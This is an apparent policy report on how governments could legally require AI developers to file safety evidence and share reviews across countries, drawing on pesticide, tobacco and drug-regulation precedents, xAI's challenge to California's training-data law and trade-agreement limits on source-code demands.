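These cases favour a law that sets its terms before anyone files evidence. The law should specify who may see it, what they may use it for and when any of it may become public. The law should also apply only to future releases, because a developer cannot avoid a condition on a sale it has already made.

A government should be careful about promising secrecy because it may have to keep the promise. Monsanto's only potentially successful claim was for data it had filed under an explicit promise. If an AI law says that only one agency will see a dossier, a later government may owe the developer compensation for sharing it with another country's assessor. Any plan to share evidence should therefore be in the law from the start. The 1978 pesticide rules, for example, barred the EPA from giving data to foreign or multinational pesticide companies without the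 consent of the company that submitted it.

Letting developers file evidence in confidence removes much of the remaining legal risk. Texas required almost the same tobacco ingredient lists as Massachusetts but barred officials from publishing trade secrets. Minnesota made public only the use of a few named substances, including arsenic, lead and formaldehyde. The tobacco companies complied with both laws and never challenged them. An AI law could similarly require developers to give the assessor a full dossier but make only specific dangers public.

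A law that allows officials to publish secrets should require a stronger reason than that publication "could" help. Under the 1978 rules, the EPA could reveal a manufacturing process only after determining that this was necessary to protect against an unreasonable risk of injury to health or the environment.

The government would also be legally safer if it gave developers more than permission to trade in return for their evidence. Pesticide companies got exclusive use of their data, but AI developers would gain little from that. Protection from some kinds of liability, which Kolt and colleagues suggest for information that companies report, might be more useful to them. That protection, combined with a licence required only for unusually dangerous models, would make the arrangement look much more like Monsanto's.

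### xAI's challenge to California

California is defending AB 2013, which has few of these features. The law requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data on their own websites before making a system available to Californians. It applies to systems released since January 2022, including free ones. The summary must cover 12 topics, according to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026), including who owns the datasets, whether they contain personal information and when the developer collected them. Unlike SB 53, AB 2013 makes no exception for trade secrets.

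Elon Musk's xAI sued California's attorney general in December 2025, three days before the state's training data law took effect. Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes xAI calling the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". xAI argues that the law violates its property and speech rights and is too vague.

Hattingh (2026), in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, doubts xAI's property claim. xAI probably has valuable methods for choosing and filtering data, but it could disclose that it filters its data without explaining how. OpenAI and Anthropic had already published summaries, and it would be unusual for such general information to count as a trade secret. xAI argues, however, that even a partial account of its sources could reveal to competitors what data to collect.

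Hattingh thinks California's position is weaker for the years before the law took effect. The state can say that developers accept the rule by choosing to do business there, but they cannot undo a release from 2022. Hattingh also accepts that disclosure to regulators might meet some of the public's need for the information. An assessor could use it to check, for example, whether a model had seen the answers to a safety test during training, though it would not help a user choose between products.

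The speech claim may matter more for other AI laws because it does not depend on whether the information is secret. The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. xAI argues that California is forcing it to talk about how it builds its Grok models. It wants the courts to apply strict scrutiny, which would require the state to show that it has a compelling interest and that the law is closely fitted to that interest.

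California answers that the summaries are factual information about a product, for which courts apply a less demanding test. Under a stricter test, many ordinary labelling rules would be in doubt. The Knight First Amendment Institute supports the state on this point, although it exists to defend free speech. In *Public Needs Greater Transparency Into How Generative AI Systems Are Built*, it argues that governments need substantial leeway to require accurate and useful information about commercial products.

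On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block California's training-data disclosure law while xAI's case against it continues. He treated the required summaries as probably commercial speech and applied intermediate scrutiny. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his criticism of xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry. He also wrote that the company had shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits", according to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026). To block the law, however, xAI had to show that it was likely to win.

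xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. At the hearing on 18 November, Judge Danielle Forrest asked the state's lawyer where its power to demand information would end. The court had not published a decision by 28 November. AB 2013 remains in force, and xAI has published a summary that describes its data in broad categories. The appeal concerns only whether to suspend the law for now, so neither side can win the whole case this way.

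Letting a developer file evidence in confidence protects its trade secrets, but does not necessarily answer a First Amendment claim. In NetChoice v. Bonta (2024), the Ninth Circuit blocked a California requirement that online businesses write reports on how their services might harm children, even though the state would have kept the reports confidential. The court objected that the state was making companies give opinions about harmful content.

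A developer could use that reasoning against a duty to assess its model's risks in writing, such as the summaries of internal use that SB 53 requires. The state could answer that whether a model can help make a weapon is a question of fact, unlike what children should see. A demand for existing test results or incident logs would be easier to defend because the developer has already recorded the facts. Asking the developer to explain why the remaining risk is acceptable comes closer to asking for an opinion.

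### Does a licence restrain speech?

Requiring approval before release raises a different speech problem. If releasing a model counts as speech, a licence requirement could be a prior restraint, which is a rule that blocks speech before it happens. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints.

Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to build models but not the weights. They start with the case of Daniel Bernstein, who needed a government licence under arms export rules to publish his encryption program, Snuffle. A district court agreed with him that software could be speech. On appeal, the Ninth Circuit distinguished code that people can read from code that only instructs a machine. A model's weights are long lists of numbers that mean little to a human reader, so they seem closer to the second kind. The case never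 reached the Supreme Court, and Mark and Scher consider the question unsettled.

Even if the First Amendment protects models, Mark and Scher expect courts to allow a licensing scheme with proper procedures. Much would depend on how specific the rules were. A developer should be able to find out what it must show and to challenge a refusal. On that view, a compulsory version of Washington's unpublished review framework would be hard to defend.

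The government would find it much harder to justify keeping AI research secret than licensing products. To classify a paper about training methods, it would have to show that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. A market-access condition avoids this problem if it requires researchers to give evidence to an assessor but doesn't stop them from publishing their own work.

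### Can a president require a licence?

Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026) argues that President Trump could not lawfully have made the review in his June 2026 executive order compulsory. A mandatory licence would have needed either an existing statute, which the order does not cite, or a new act of Congress. The essay predicts that courts would quickly block a licence with no plausible legal basis, even with a Supreme Court majority sympathetic to Trump.

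Mark and Scher reach the same conclusion through the major questions doctrine, which requires an agency to have clear permission from Congress before it makes decisions of vast economic or political importance. Deciding which AI models Americans may use would very probably qualify. They also warn that the normal federal rulemaking process may be too slow for AI, so Congress would have to give an agency enough authority to update its tests without needing a new law each time.

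Congress has already given the president some power by authorising export controls, which the Commerce Department used against Anthropic in June. But those controls concern foreigners' access to technology, and using them to require a general licence for sales to Americans would invite the objection that Congress never approved such a requirement. Mark and Scher think emergency powers might also allow restrictions in a true emergency, but a routine demand for dossiers is not an emergency measure.

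When a developer agrees to an informal request, the courts have much less to review. OpenAI, for example, had no licence refusal to appeal when it limited the release of GPT-5.6 in June. Just Security adds that the largest companies may like this arrangement, because they can help write the rules and smaller competitors cannot. Without a statute, Washington cannot openly require evidence, but it can still get some through private pressure.

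American states can regulate sales within their borders without permission from Congress, unless federal law overrides them. In 1919, the Supreme Court held in Corn Products Refining Co. v. Eddy that a manufacturer has no constitutional right to sell goods without giving buyers fair information about them. Judge Torruella read "fair information" narrowly in the tobacco case, as possibly requiring less than a full list of ingredients.

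### Source code and trade agreements

Countries that buy American models face different constraints. The USMCA is the trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada. Its Article 19.16 bars a member from requiring a company from another member to hand over its software's source code, or give access to it, as a condition of importing, distributing, selling or using the software. The ban also covers algorithms expressed in that code. Canada therefore could not normally make every American developer file its source code before selling there.

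The article makes an exception for regulators and courts, which can require a company to preserve its code and make it available for a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action or court case, provided they protect it from unauthorised disclosure. Canada could probably use this exception to examine a particular model after an incident, but a standing demand for code from every developer would be much harder to justify as "specific".

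The CPTPP, a trade agreement among Pacific countries that Britain has joined, contains a similar ban in Article 14.17. The article does not mention algorithms, and it covers only mass-market software, excluding software used for critical infrastructure. But it has no express exception for regulators' investigations, so a member that wanted to inspect code would have to rely on the agreement's general exceptions, such as those for measures necessary to protect human life or health, or on its security exception.

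Neither ban covers every developer or every demand. The United States, China and the EU are not members of the CPTPP, so Britain could demand source code from a company in California without breaking Article 14.17. A country can also ask its own developers for anything its domestic law allows. Both agreements exempt government purchasing, so a ministry can refuse to buy a model unless it sees the code.

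Most of the evidence assessors want is probably not source code. Evaluation results and incident logs record what a model did, and a list of training data describes what went into it. But the programs that train and run a model clearly are source code, and a detailed description of a training method might count as an algorithm under the USMCA.

Weights are the hardest to classify. People neither write them nor can read them as instructions, so in ordinary language they are not source code. Under the USMCA, however, an algorithm is a defined sequence of steps taken to solve a problem or obtain a result. A developer could argue that its weights determine such a sequence, while a regulator could answer that the weights are not "expressed in" any source code. An assessor can avoid much of this argument by testing the model through a secure connection instead of asking for a copy.

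The USMCA's members were due to review the agreement in July 2026 and decide whether to extend it for another 16 years. Under its original terms, if they don't agree to extend it, they must review it every year and it stays in force until 2036, though any member can withdraw with six months' notice. In October 2023, during World Trade Organization (WTO) talks on digital trade, the US government stopped supporting a ban on requiring companies to disclose source code, saying that Congress needed room to regulate technology companies.

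Existing WTO rules are less specific. The Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade forbids product regulations that restrict trade more than necessary to achieve a legitimate aim, such as national security or human health or safety. It also requires countries to treat foreign products no less favourably than similar domestic ones. A threshold based on computing power might catch mostly American companies, but a country could defend it if it applied the same threshold to its own developers and could show that the threshold is connected to risk.

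That agreement covers goods, such as a robot with an AI model inside. A chatbot that people use online is more likely to be a service, and the WTO's rules for services depend heavily on what each country has promised to open to foreign companies. In both cases, a government could more easily defend a demand for test results than a long ban on sales while it reviewed them.

### From firm ground to exposed

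The table ranks the main demands by how well they would probably survive a legal challenge in the United States or under these trade agreements, safest first.

| Demand | Footing | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Existing test results and incident logs, filed in confidence on terms set in advance | Firm | A developer may argue that its model is too ordinary for Monsanto to apply |
| Access to a model or its code for a specific investigation | Fairly firm | The CPTPP has no express exception for regulators |
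| Published summaries in general terms | Fairly firm for now | The Ninth Circuit has yet to rule on xAI's appeal |
| Written judgments about a model's risks, even in confidence | Uncertain | The Ninth Circuit has blocked a comparable duty to report on harm to children |
| A compulsory US licence before release | Weak without an act of Congress | Speech claims could continue after Congress acted |
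| Source code from every foreign developer as a condition of sale | Weak within the USMCA and CPTPP | The government would need to fit a standing demand into a narrow exception |
| Publication of detailed training methods | Weakest | A US court could block the rule or require compensation |

Congress could greatly strengthen a compulsory licence by passing a law with clear criteria and a right of appeal. A new law would help less if the government wanted to publish secrets it had already promised to protect, because under Monsanto it might still have to compensate their owners.

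## How could one country's review count in others?

A small country that demands evidence on its own may drive a developer away, because a filing takes the same work and a leak does the same damage however few customers the country has. Drug regulators reduce a similar problem by sharing work through three arrangements, each requiring more trust than the last. Under harmonisation, they agree on what evidence to ask for and in what format, but each still decides for itself. Under reliance, a regulator uses another's assessment when making its own decision. Under mutual recognition, each side accepts the other's inspections, tests or certificates as its own.

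### One format, separate decisions

In 1990, drug regulators and industry associations from the United States, Europe and Japan founded what is now the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH). Until then, a company that wanted to sell a drug in all three places often had to write three different applications and sometimes repeat tests. The ICH writes guidelines on how to test medicines and report the results. *International Council for Harmonisation (ICH)*, by the Swiss drug regulator Swissmedic, describes the aim as minimising duplication in both developing and authorising medicines.

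The ICH's Common Technical Document, agreed in 2000, divides a drug application into five modules. Module 1 holds the forms, labels and other material specific to one region. Module 2 summarises the scientific evidence. The full evidence is in Module 3 on manufacturing, Module 4 on animal and laboratory studies, and Module 5 on trials in people. A company can send much the same file to several regulators and change mainly the first module.

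Regulators that use the format can still reach different conclusions from the same reports, so the FDA can approve a drug that the EMA rejects. They can also ask for different amounts of evidence. The FDA has long wanted data on individual patients that the EMA usually did without.

The saving is hard to measure because nobody knows how many extra tests and documents companies would have produced without the ICH. In *ICH instilling harmony for 30 years and never more relevant than today*, EFPIA, the trade association for Europe's large drug companies, credits the electronic version of the document with making simultaneous applications possible. That is plausible, but EFPIA represents the companies that benefit. The work is unfinished. In May 2025 the ICH endorsed a draft revision of the manufacturing section, according to Swissmedic's *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation*.

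Companies helped found the ICH, so they helped decide what evidence regulators would ask them for. The sociologists John Abraham and Tim Reed argued in 2002 that regulators and companies in the ICH had used the language of scientific progress to justify looser animal safety tests. On 23 October 2015, the ICH became a non-profit association under Swiss law (ICH 2021). The reform made an assembly its governing body and opened membership to more regulators and industry groups (IFPMA 2015).

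Industry members can vote on many matters, but Pharmaceutical Technology reports that they have no vote on choosing topics for new guidelines or on adopting, changing or withdrawing guidelines. Founding regulators must apply every guideline, while newer regulatory members can start with a core set. Each regulator declares for itself that it has applied the guidelines required of it.

An AI equivalent would face the same problem with industry's role, and it would probably be worse, because developers employ many of the people who know how to test advanced models. Those experts would have to help write the technical guidance. A voting rule like the ICH's could make use of their expertise while leaving the final choice of evidence to the assessors.

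### Accepting another country's inspections

The EU and the United States agreed in 1998 to rely on each other's inspections of drug factories, but never fully carried out the agreement. EMA's *Questions & Answers on the impact of Mutual Recognition Agreement* (2026) describes how their second attempt succeeded.

The regulators began by checking each other. EU countries already audited one another's inspectorates, and the FDA began observing these audits in 2014. It first watched British and Norwegian auditors examine Sweden's inspectorate, then observed 13 more audits by March 2017, according to the regulatory affairs society RAPS (2017). The EU confirmed in June 2017 that the FDA's inspections were equivalent to its own. When the new agreement took effect that November, the FDA had approved only some of the EU's inspectorates, including those of France, Italy and Spain. It approved Germany's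 in June 2019 and Slovakia's, the last, in July 2019.

The two sides now normally avoid repeating each other's inspections, though either can still inspect a factory in the other's territory at any time. European importers also no longer have to run laboratory tests on each batch of American medicine if the manufacturer has done them in the United States. The agreement does not yet cover human vaccines or products made from human plasma, and it excludes human blood and tissues.

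Since October 2025, European regulators have also been able to rely on FDA inspections in other countries, for example at a factory in India. They decide case by case and may postpone their own visit. A company can speed up the process by sending the FDA's report with its application.

Even two rich allies with experienced inspectors took 21 years to get from their first agreement to a complete one. The complete agreement covers only whether a factory follows good manufacturing practice, and each side still decides for itself whether a drug is safe and works. An AI agreement could also start with something narrow, such as accepting another country's inspection of how securely a developer stores its models.

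### How regulators exchange trade secrets

An inspection report may describe how a company makes its product, so the FDA and the EMA needed a way to share confidential information. *EMA and FDA to Begin Sharing Commercially Confidential Information* (Brennan, 2017) reported that they announced one in August 2017. US law lets the FDA give foreign governments certain trade secrets in limited circumstances. The head of the FDA first certified that the EMA and the European Commission's health department had the legal authority and demonstrated ability to protect those secrets.

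In return, the two European bodies made written promises, which the FDA has published. If someone requests the documents under EU freedom of information law, the bodies will in good faith use any suitable exemption to refuse. If a court or parliament tries to obtain the documents, they will tell the FDA promptly, as far as the inquiry allows. They will also tell the FDA promptly if a change in EU law weakens their promises. They can pass trade secrets to an EU country's regulator only if that regulator has its own arrangement with the FDA.

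None of this is legally binding, because the documents expressly create no rights under international law. The main sanction for a regulator that leaked a secret is that it would probably receive no more secrets.

AI assessors could copy most of this. Under Article 78 of the EU AI Act, the Commission can already exchange confidential information with foreign regulators that have signed suitable confidentiality arrangements. If Britain signed one, a British assessor might lawfully receive a dossier filed in Brussels. The restriction on passing secrets further would matter even more for AI than for medicine, since a stolen model may be more dangerous than a stolen drug formula.

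### Reviewing the same file together

In May 2019, the FDA started Project Orbis, which lets several regulators review a cancer drug at about the same time. The FDA's *Project Orbis* lists eight partner agencies, in Australia, Brazil, Canada, Israel, Japan, Singapore, Switzerland and the United Kingdom.

The FDA asks its partners whether they want to join the review of a particular drug. For each application, the company then signs a separate letter for each partner agency, allowing the FDA to share data with it. FDA's *Project Orbis Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the agencies hold regular calls, exchange analyses and show one another their questions before sending them to the company, which reduces duplicate questions. Each agency still makes its own decision on its own timetable. In the first Orbis review, Canada approved a slightly different use of the treatment than the United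 States and Australia did.

How much the agencies share depends on when the company applies to a partner agency. *Project Orbis*, from the British drug regulator MHRA, distinguishes companies that apply to a partner within about a month of applying to the FDA from those that apply later. If a company applies late enough, the partner may receive the FDA's reviews without joining any meetings.

Skerritt, Mayer and Francer, who work at the University of Melbourne and the drug company Eli Lilly, give the best summary of the results in *Strengthening the Use of International Collaborative Regulatory Assessments and Regulatory Alignment* (2025). By September 2024 the FDA had approved 101 cancer medicines through Orbis, and 88 of those had also been approved by at least one partner. For Orbis drugs, companies applied to Australia 395 days sooner after their FDA application than they did for other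 cancer drugs, and to Switzerland 233 days sooner. Reviews were 120 days shorter in Switzerland and 77 days shorter in Canada, but 23 days longer in Australia and 50 days longer in Brazil.

These comparisons probably overstate Orbis's benefits, because it mainly takes drugs promising enough for the FDA's priority review. Companies might have hurried to sell those drugs abroad anyway. Coordination also creates difficulties, and the FDA mentions time zones, translation and different review deadlines in its slides.

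Swiss figures suggest that seeing the FDA's analysis hasn't led the Swiss regulator to simply copy the FDA's decisions. Swissmedic's *Project Orbis* reports that the two regulators reached the same decision on 88% of applications for new cancer drugs within Orbis and 82% outside it. The Swiss regulator approved almost the same share of all applications in each group, 77% within Orbis and 76% outside it.

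The Access Consortium divides the work more fully. Its members are the regulators of Australia, Canada, Singapore, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, but not the FDA. Each regulator reads the parts of the application that concern its own country. Usually only one reviews each of the three large scientific modules, while the others check its work and help write a single list of questions. Each regulator then decides separately whether to approve the drug. By the end of 2023 they had approved 60 new drugs this way.

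Companies normally applied to these countries 330 to 467 days after applying to the FDA, but for drugs in the Access scheme the gap was only 68 to 93 days. Reviews were only 5 days faster in Canada and 27 days faster in Australia, so the larger gain came from companies applying sooner. Companies also chose which drugs to put through the scheme, so the scheme may not have caused the whole difference.

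Differences in members' requirements still deter companies. Skerritt and colleagues report that some Access regulators require very extensive manufacturing data, so companies may leave those countries out or avoid the scheme entirely. If AI assessors shared a review, the member with the most requirements could likewise deter developers from using it at all, and the other members would lose the benefit.

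### Certificates with a ceiling

Common Criteria is closer to AI in subject matter. It is an international standard for testing the security of products such as smart cards and firewalls. A manufacturer hires a laboratory licensed under a national scheme and gives it confidential design documents. The laboratory checks that the product does what the manufacturer claims and looks for ways to break in. A government-backed body then reviews the laboratory's work and issues a certificate. Other countries in the Common Criteria arrangement accept the certificate without seeing the design documents.

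Governments accept foreign Common Criteria certificates only up to a certain level of assurance. The standard has seven levels, and a laboratory sees more of the design at each higher level, including source code from level 4. Common Criteria's *Certified Products* explains that foreign governments treat most certificates at level 3 or above as level 2. The limit rises to level 4 if the manufacturer follows a set of requirements that an approved international group wrote for that type of product. A country that wants more assurance has to arrange its own evaluation.

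Countries without laboratories can join too. According to Common Criteria's *News and Events*, Cyprus joined in August 2025 as a "certificate consuming" participant, meaning it accepts certificates but does not issue them.

Countries could accept one another's audits up to a set level of the AI Assurance Levels that Brundage and colleagues propose, starting now with the lowest and raising the limit as auditors improve. Because the evidence would stay with one auditor, the risk of a leak would grow little as more countries joined. But a Common Criteria certificate covers a particular version of a product. If AI certificates worked the same way, developers change their models so often that a certificate might be out of date before most countries had used it.

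### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes enforcing common AI rules through trade. Governments would create an International AI Organization to set minimum standards, check whether each country's regulators met them, and certify countries. Each country would remain responsible for its own developers.

A certified country might have to require a licence for any model trained with more than 10²⁴ calculations, a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Before training, the developer would tell its national regulator about the data, training procedure and computers it planned to use. The international organisation would check whether the country had passed such a law and could enforce it.

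Countries in the scheme would ban imports of goods whose supply chain included AI from an uncertified country. They could also refuse to export advanced chips to that country. To keep its own certificate, a country might have to write these bans into law. Governments often hesitate to punish one another for breaking an agreement, but these penalties would apply automatically unless governments acted to stop them.

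Aviation already works in a similar way. A United Nations agency audits how well each country supervises its airlines. If the US aviation regulator finds that a country falls short of the agency's standards, it can bar that country's airlines from the United States. Trager and colleagues also cite the body that sets rules against money laundering, which publicly lists countries with weak controls. Between 2012 and 2022, the share of countries complying with its recommendations rose from 36% to 76%, though Trager and colleagues acknowledge that its effect on money laundering is hard to assess.

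Under this proposal, if America had a certificate, a French official would know that American regulators were competent but would not receive an American developer's test results. Trager and colleagues intend this, because they want national regulators to act as a "firewall" that keeps technical secrets from foreign rivals. A country that wanted to examine the evidence itself would still have to demand it from the developer or make a sharing agreement.

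The import ban would also be hard to use against the countries that matter most. The United States has no compulsory review of AI models, so it would probably fail standards like these. Other countries would then have to ban products built with American AI, including much ordinary software. It would also be difficult to trace which model was used in making a product.

*Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a shorter account by Trager, Kreps and Harack, suggests starting with a few major countries. That would be easier to negotiate, but the threat of losing market access would be weak unless those countries had large markets. According to the main proposal, if one country later left, others might follow.

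### What the AI institutes have agreed on

AI's closest equivalent to the ICH is a network of government testing institutes. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. They formed it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and made the United Kingdom its coordinator, as the British government announced in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The new name reflects a narrower focus on how to measure AI.

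Members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science had just completed their first joint guidance when they met in Seoul in July 2026. The network's *Best Practice* (2026) explains how outside evaluators should run existing automated tests, in which software marks a model's answers. Evaluators should first write down exactly what they want to measure. To compare two models, they should score the answers in the same way, but they may need to word the questions differently so that each model performs as well as it can. If they adjust a test as they go, they should record each change and its effect on the results. They should also check the automatic marking against human judgments.

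An assessor in Tokyo could then see how one in London got a result, and perhaps avoid repeating the test. But the guidance does not cover what developers should file or how to interpret results. It also leaves out several kinds of test that a regulator would want: attempts to get round safeguards, tests of how likely a model is to misbehave, and studies of how much a model helps someone carry out a task. It leaves most of the problems specific to testing agents to other documents.

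The members plan to work next on further guidance, particularly on agents, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). They have also published separate papers on open questions. Canada's institute argues that evaluators should share as much as possible about their methods, but withhold sensitive material such as test questions about weapons or successful tricks for getting past safeguards. Withholding this material from publication is sensible, but assessors who rely on one another would need a secure way to exchange it, because they cannot check a safeguard test without knowing which tricks it used.

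### What a common AI dossier would need

A common dossier could copy the structure of the drug document, with a shared technical core and a small module for each country's own demands. For example, the results of a hacking test would go in the core, and a Chinese regulator's list of blocked keywords would go in the national module. The model report under the EU's code of practice is the most obvious starting point. The table shows what else assessors could use and what they would still have to agree on.

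| Part of the dossier | What already exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Which model the file describes | Model reports that developers must keep up to date | A shared rule on which updates or new tools make old results invalid |
| Dangerous abilities | The network's guidance on automated tests | Joint guidance on agents, and agreement on which results should cause concern |
| Safeguards | Tests by individual institutes | A common measure of how much effort it takes to get round them |
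| Behaviour in real use | Developers' own comparisons with tests | A standard method that allows for models recognising a test |
| Incidents | Reporting rules in the EU and California | One definition of an incident and one form for reporting it |
| Permission to share | Letters and confidentiality commitments between drug regulators | Similar documents for AI that also cover security |

Countries would probably find it hardest to agree on what results mean. Drug regulators often disagree about whether a benefit justifies a risk, but they share a long tradition of clinical trials and mostly accept the same kinds of proof. Two AI assessors could run the same test, get the same score and have no common basis for deciding whether it was alarming. They could still share the results and decide separately, as drug regulators do.

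Assessors also need enough raw data to check a result. If the core contained full transcripts and the settings for each test, a second assessor could recheck a sample instead of repeating the whole assessment.

### Ten small markets, one review

The earlier example of an invented small market shows why sharing a review could change a developer's decision to leave. A three-month delay, the filing and the risk of disclosure together cost the developer €40 million more than it earned there, so it left. The next table compares that market with ten identical ones, in millions of euros.

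| | One market alone | Ten markets, ten reviews | Ten markets, one shared review |
|---|---|---|---|
| V: a year's profit | 40 | 400 | 400 |
| D: loss from delay | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| C: cost of filing | 10 | 100 | 10 |
| L: expected loss from disclosure | 60 | 600 | 60 |
| V − D − C − L | −40 | −400 | 230 |

The developer would leave each of the ten countries if they acted separately, but would stay if they shared one review. Profit and delay grow with the number of markets, while the cost and the risk of disclosure stay the same because the developer files once and the filing is stored in one place. Each country adds 30 and the fixed cost is 70, so three countries would be enough to make the developer stay.

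Most of the gain comes from keeping the sensitive evidence in one place, with the other countries reading the lead assessor's report or visiting to check the original. Harmonisation alone would not be enough. If the ten countries agreed on a format but each still demanded its own copy, the developer might spend 10 on the first filing and 1 on each of the others. The result would still be negative, at 400 − 100 − 19 − 600 = −319, because ten assessors could each leak the file.

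A slow joint review could eliminate the gain. If the ten countries took nine months instead of three, D would rise to 300 and the surplus would fall to 30. If they took a full year, the developer would again do better to leave.

Enough of the countries must also enforce the requirement. If the developer refuses to file and some of them let it sell anyway, it earns 40 in each of those countries and pays nothing for the review. With six such countries it would earn 240, slightly more than the 230 it gets by complying. At least five of the ten must therefore be willing to keep the product out, and the developer must believe that they are. A government under pressure from its own businesses might be tempted to let the product in and rely on the others to exclude it.

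The Access Consortium is the closest real comparison. Its members are mid-sized markets, and companies applied to them much sooner after applying to the FDA when one application could cover several members. But companies take part voluntarily and want a regulator's approval, so Access does not show how they would respond to a joint demand they disliked.

### Choosing the easiest reviewer

If one country's approval counts everywhere, a developer will look for the country with the least demanding review. Countries that want the developer's investment or review fees have a reason to make their reviews less demanding. Common Criteria has a similar problem, since the manufacturer chooses and pays the laboratory that evaluates its product.

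Drug regulators limit the danger by recognising only agencies they have checked, and only for some products. Britain's fastest route allows it to approve a medicine within 60 days based on a trusted foreign regulator's decision. But Skerritt and colleagues note that the route excludes the first drugs of a new type, as well as cell and tissue therapies. New Zealand's proposed route would require two foreign approvals. Skerritt and colleagues criticise these limits because they slow access to medicines. The limits are more attractive for AI, because a lax assessor could do the most harm by approving the newest and most capable models.

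A group of AI assessors could also take turns or draw lots for each review, so that the developer couldn't choose its reviewer. A second member could check each review, as in Access, and every member could keep the right to ask for the original evidence. Members would need to use that right rarely, or the developer would again face ten separate reviews.

Shared reviews can spread honest mistakes as well as careless ones. If American law had required the FDA to recognise European approvals in 1960, thalidomide would have gone on sale in the United States too. Reliance gives more protection than recognition because someone in each country still has to read the assessment and can disagree with it.

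### Unequal capacity

A country needs expertise to disagree with another country's review, and many have nobody who could judge a report on whether a model can carry out cyberattacks. A shared review would give these countries far more information than they could produce alone, but it would also make them depend on the few institutes that can test the leading models. Those institutes may not ask the questions that matter to these countries. For instance, a test in English provides little evidence about whether a model's safeguards work in Swahili.

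Trager and colleagues would let their international organisation monitor companies on behalf of countries that asked it to. Those countries would not each have to build a testing agency or protect secrets on weak computer systems. But this would help mainly with developers based in those countries, and few countries have any. A country that only buys AI would gain more from a shared team that examined the models on sale there.

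Smaller countries could also contribute without copying all of a large institute's work. One might specialise in testing a group of languages and another in checking the lead assessor's statistics. France's institute has advised evaluators with limited resources to start with the decision their work will inform, and to run light tests before deciding whether to run more thorough ones. A country deciding only whether to let hospitals use a model could follow that advice and rely on others for the hacking tests.

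### Distrust between the United States, the EU and China

Rival countries can agree on a common format for evidence, as they have in medicine. China's drug regulator joined the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH) in 2017, but its membership does not oblige anyone to give it another country's files or accept its decisions. A company that applies to sell a drug in China sends the evidence there itself. AI assessors could similarly agree with China on how to describe a test or report an incident without exchanging dossiers.

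China and other countries would find it much harder to rely on each other's reviews. China's reviews concentrate on the content of a model's answers, so a European assessor would learn little from them about cyberattacks or loss of control. China also does not belong to the international network of AI safety institutes. Trager and colleagues warn that governments might use international monitoring to learn about the most advanced companies in rival countries. They contrast this with nuclear inspections, where the countries with nuclear weapons had a common interest in keeping others from getting them.

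Trager and colleagues suggest borrowing from how the International Atomic Energy Agency handles intelligence from its members. The agency restricts sensitive material to a few staff, punishes leaks, and allows private briefings for its director. For AI, a government might tell the international body that a certain test was necessary without explaining what prompted it. They expect such measures to help only partly, and other governments would have some reason to doubt a recommendation they couldn't check.

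The United States and Europe have more to build on, because their drug regulators already exchange trade secrets. But the FDA has files to share because the law requires drug companies to submit them. CAISI, the nearest American equivalent for AI, depends on developers' cooperation, so it may not have a complete file for a European assessor to rely on. CAISI would also "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network, according to its parent body, NIST (2026).

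Washington could also prevent a shared review. In the earlier example, an American order against a developer for helping foreign assessors would cost the developer €30 billion worldwide. If sharing evidence with the ten small markets created even a 1% chance of such an order, L would rise by €300 million, turning the surplus of €230 million into a loss of €70 million. The ten countries would therefore need American consent, or at least confidence that Washington would not object, before a developer could safely file.

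Institutes would have more freedom with models from other countries. When the British and American institutes tested China's Kimi K3 together, neither government had a national company's secrets to protect. Once the weights were public, any other institute with enough computing power could repeat the tests.

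## Could evidence given to a regulator reach an international scientific panel?

Regulators can share reviews because each of them controls access to a market. International scientific efforts such as the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the International AI Safety Report advise governments about advanced models but cannot keep a model off the market. Confidential evidence can reach them only if a developer volunteers it or a government that already holds it shares it.

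### What the two panels can see

The UN panel's founding resolution, the General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), gives 40 experts the job of "synthesizing and analysing existing research" in an annual report and lets them consult outside experts informally. It does not entitle them to ask a developer for documents or oblige any government to pass on evidence it holds. The United Nations' *FAQ* states that the panel will not set rules or enforce standards, so it cannot penalize a developer for ignoring its questions.

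The panel's first publication, the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), found that government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share, so assurance of safety depends largely on developers' goodwill. The panel's own sources on Anthropic's Mythos Preview include two of Anthropic's publications. At the United Nations briefing that launched the report, co-chair Maria Ressa said only developers can see how their systems behave in the real world. She wanted independent evaluators and official statisticians to have access too, in a form that protects users' privacy.

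The International AI Safety Report is an older project that grew out of the first AI safety summit in 2023. Yoshua Bengio, the UN panel's other co-chair, leads it. Its writers also review research and have no legal right to a developer's files. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, says that the public and officials have limited knowledge of how developers build, safeguard and test most advanced models, especially those they use only internally. It accepts that companies sometimes need secrecy to protect their intellectual property.

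The European Commission can demand non-public information from AI developers on behalf of the AI Act's scientific panel, but the UN panel has no regulator to do this for it.

Developers' files would fill only some of the gaps that the UN panel lists. The panel cannot say how much AI helps people make biological weapons, and developers' unpublished tests are directly relevant to that question. It also complains that nobody measures AI's energy use in a standard way, and the AI Act already requires developers to record the energy they use in training. But the files would not settle whether AI will raise productivity across a whole economy.

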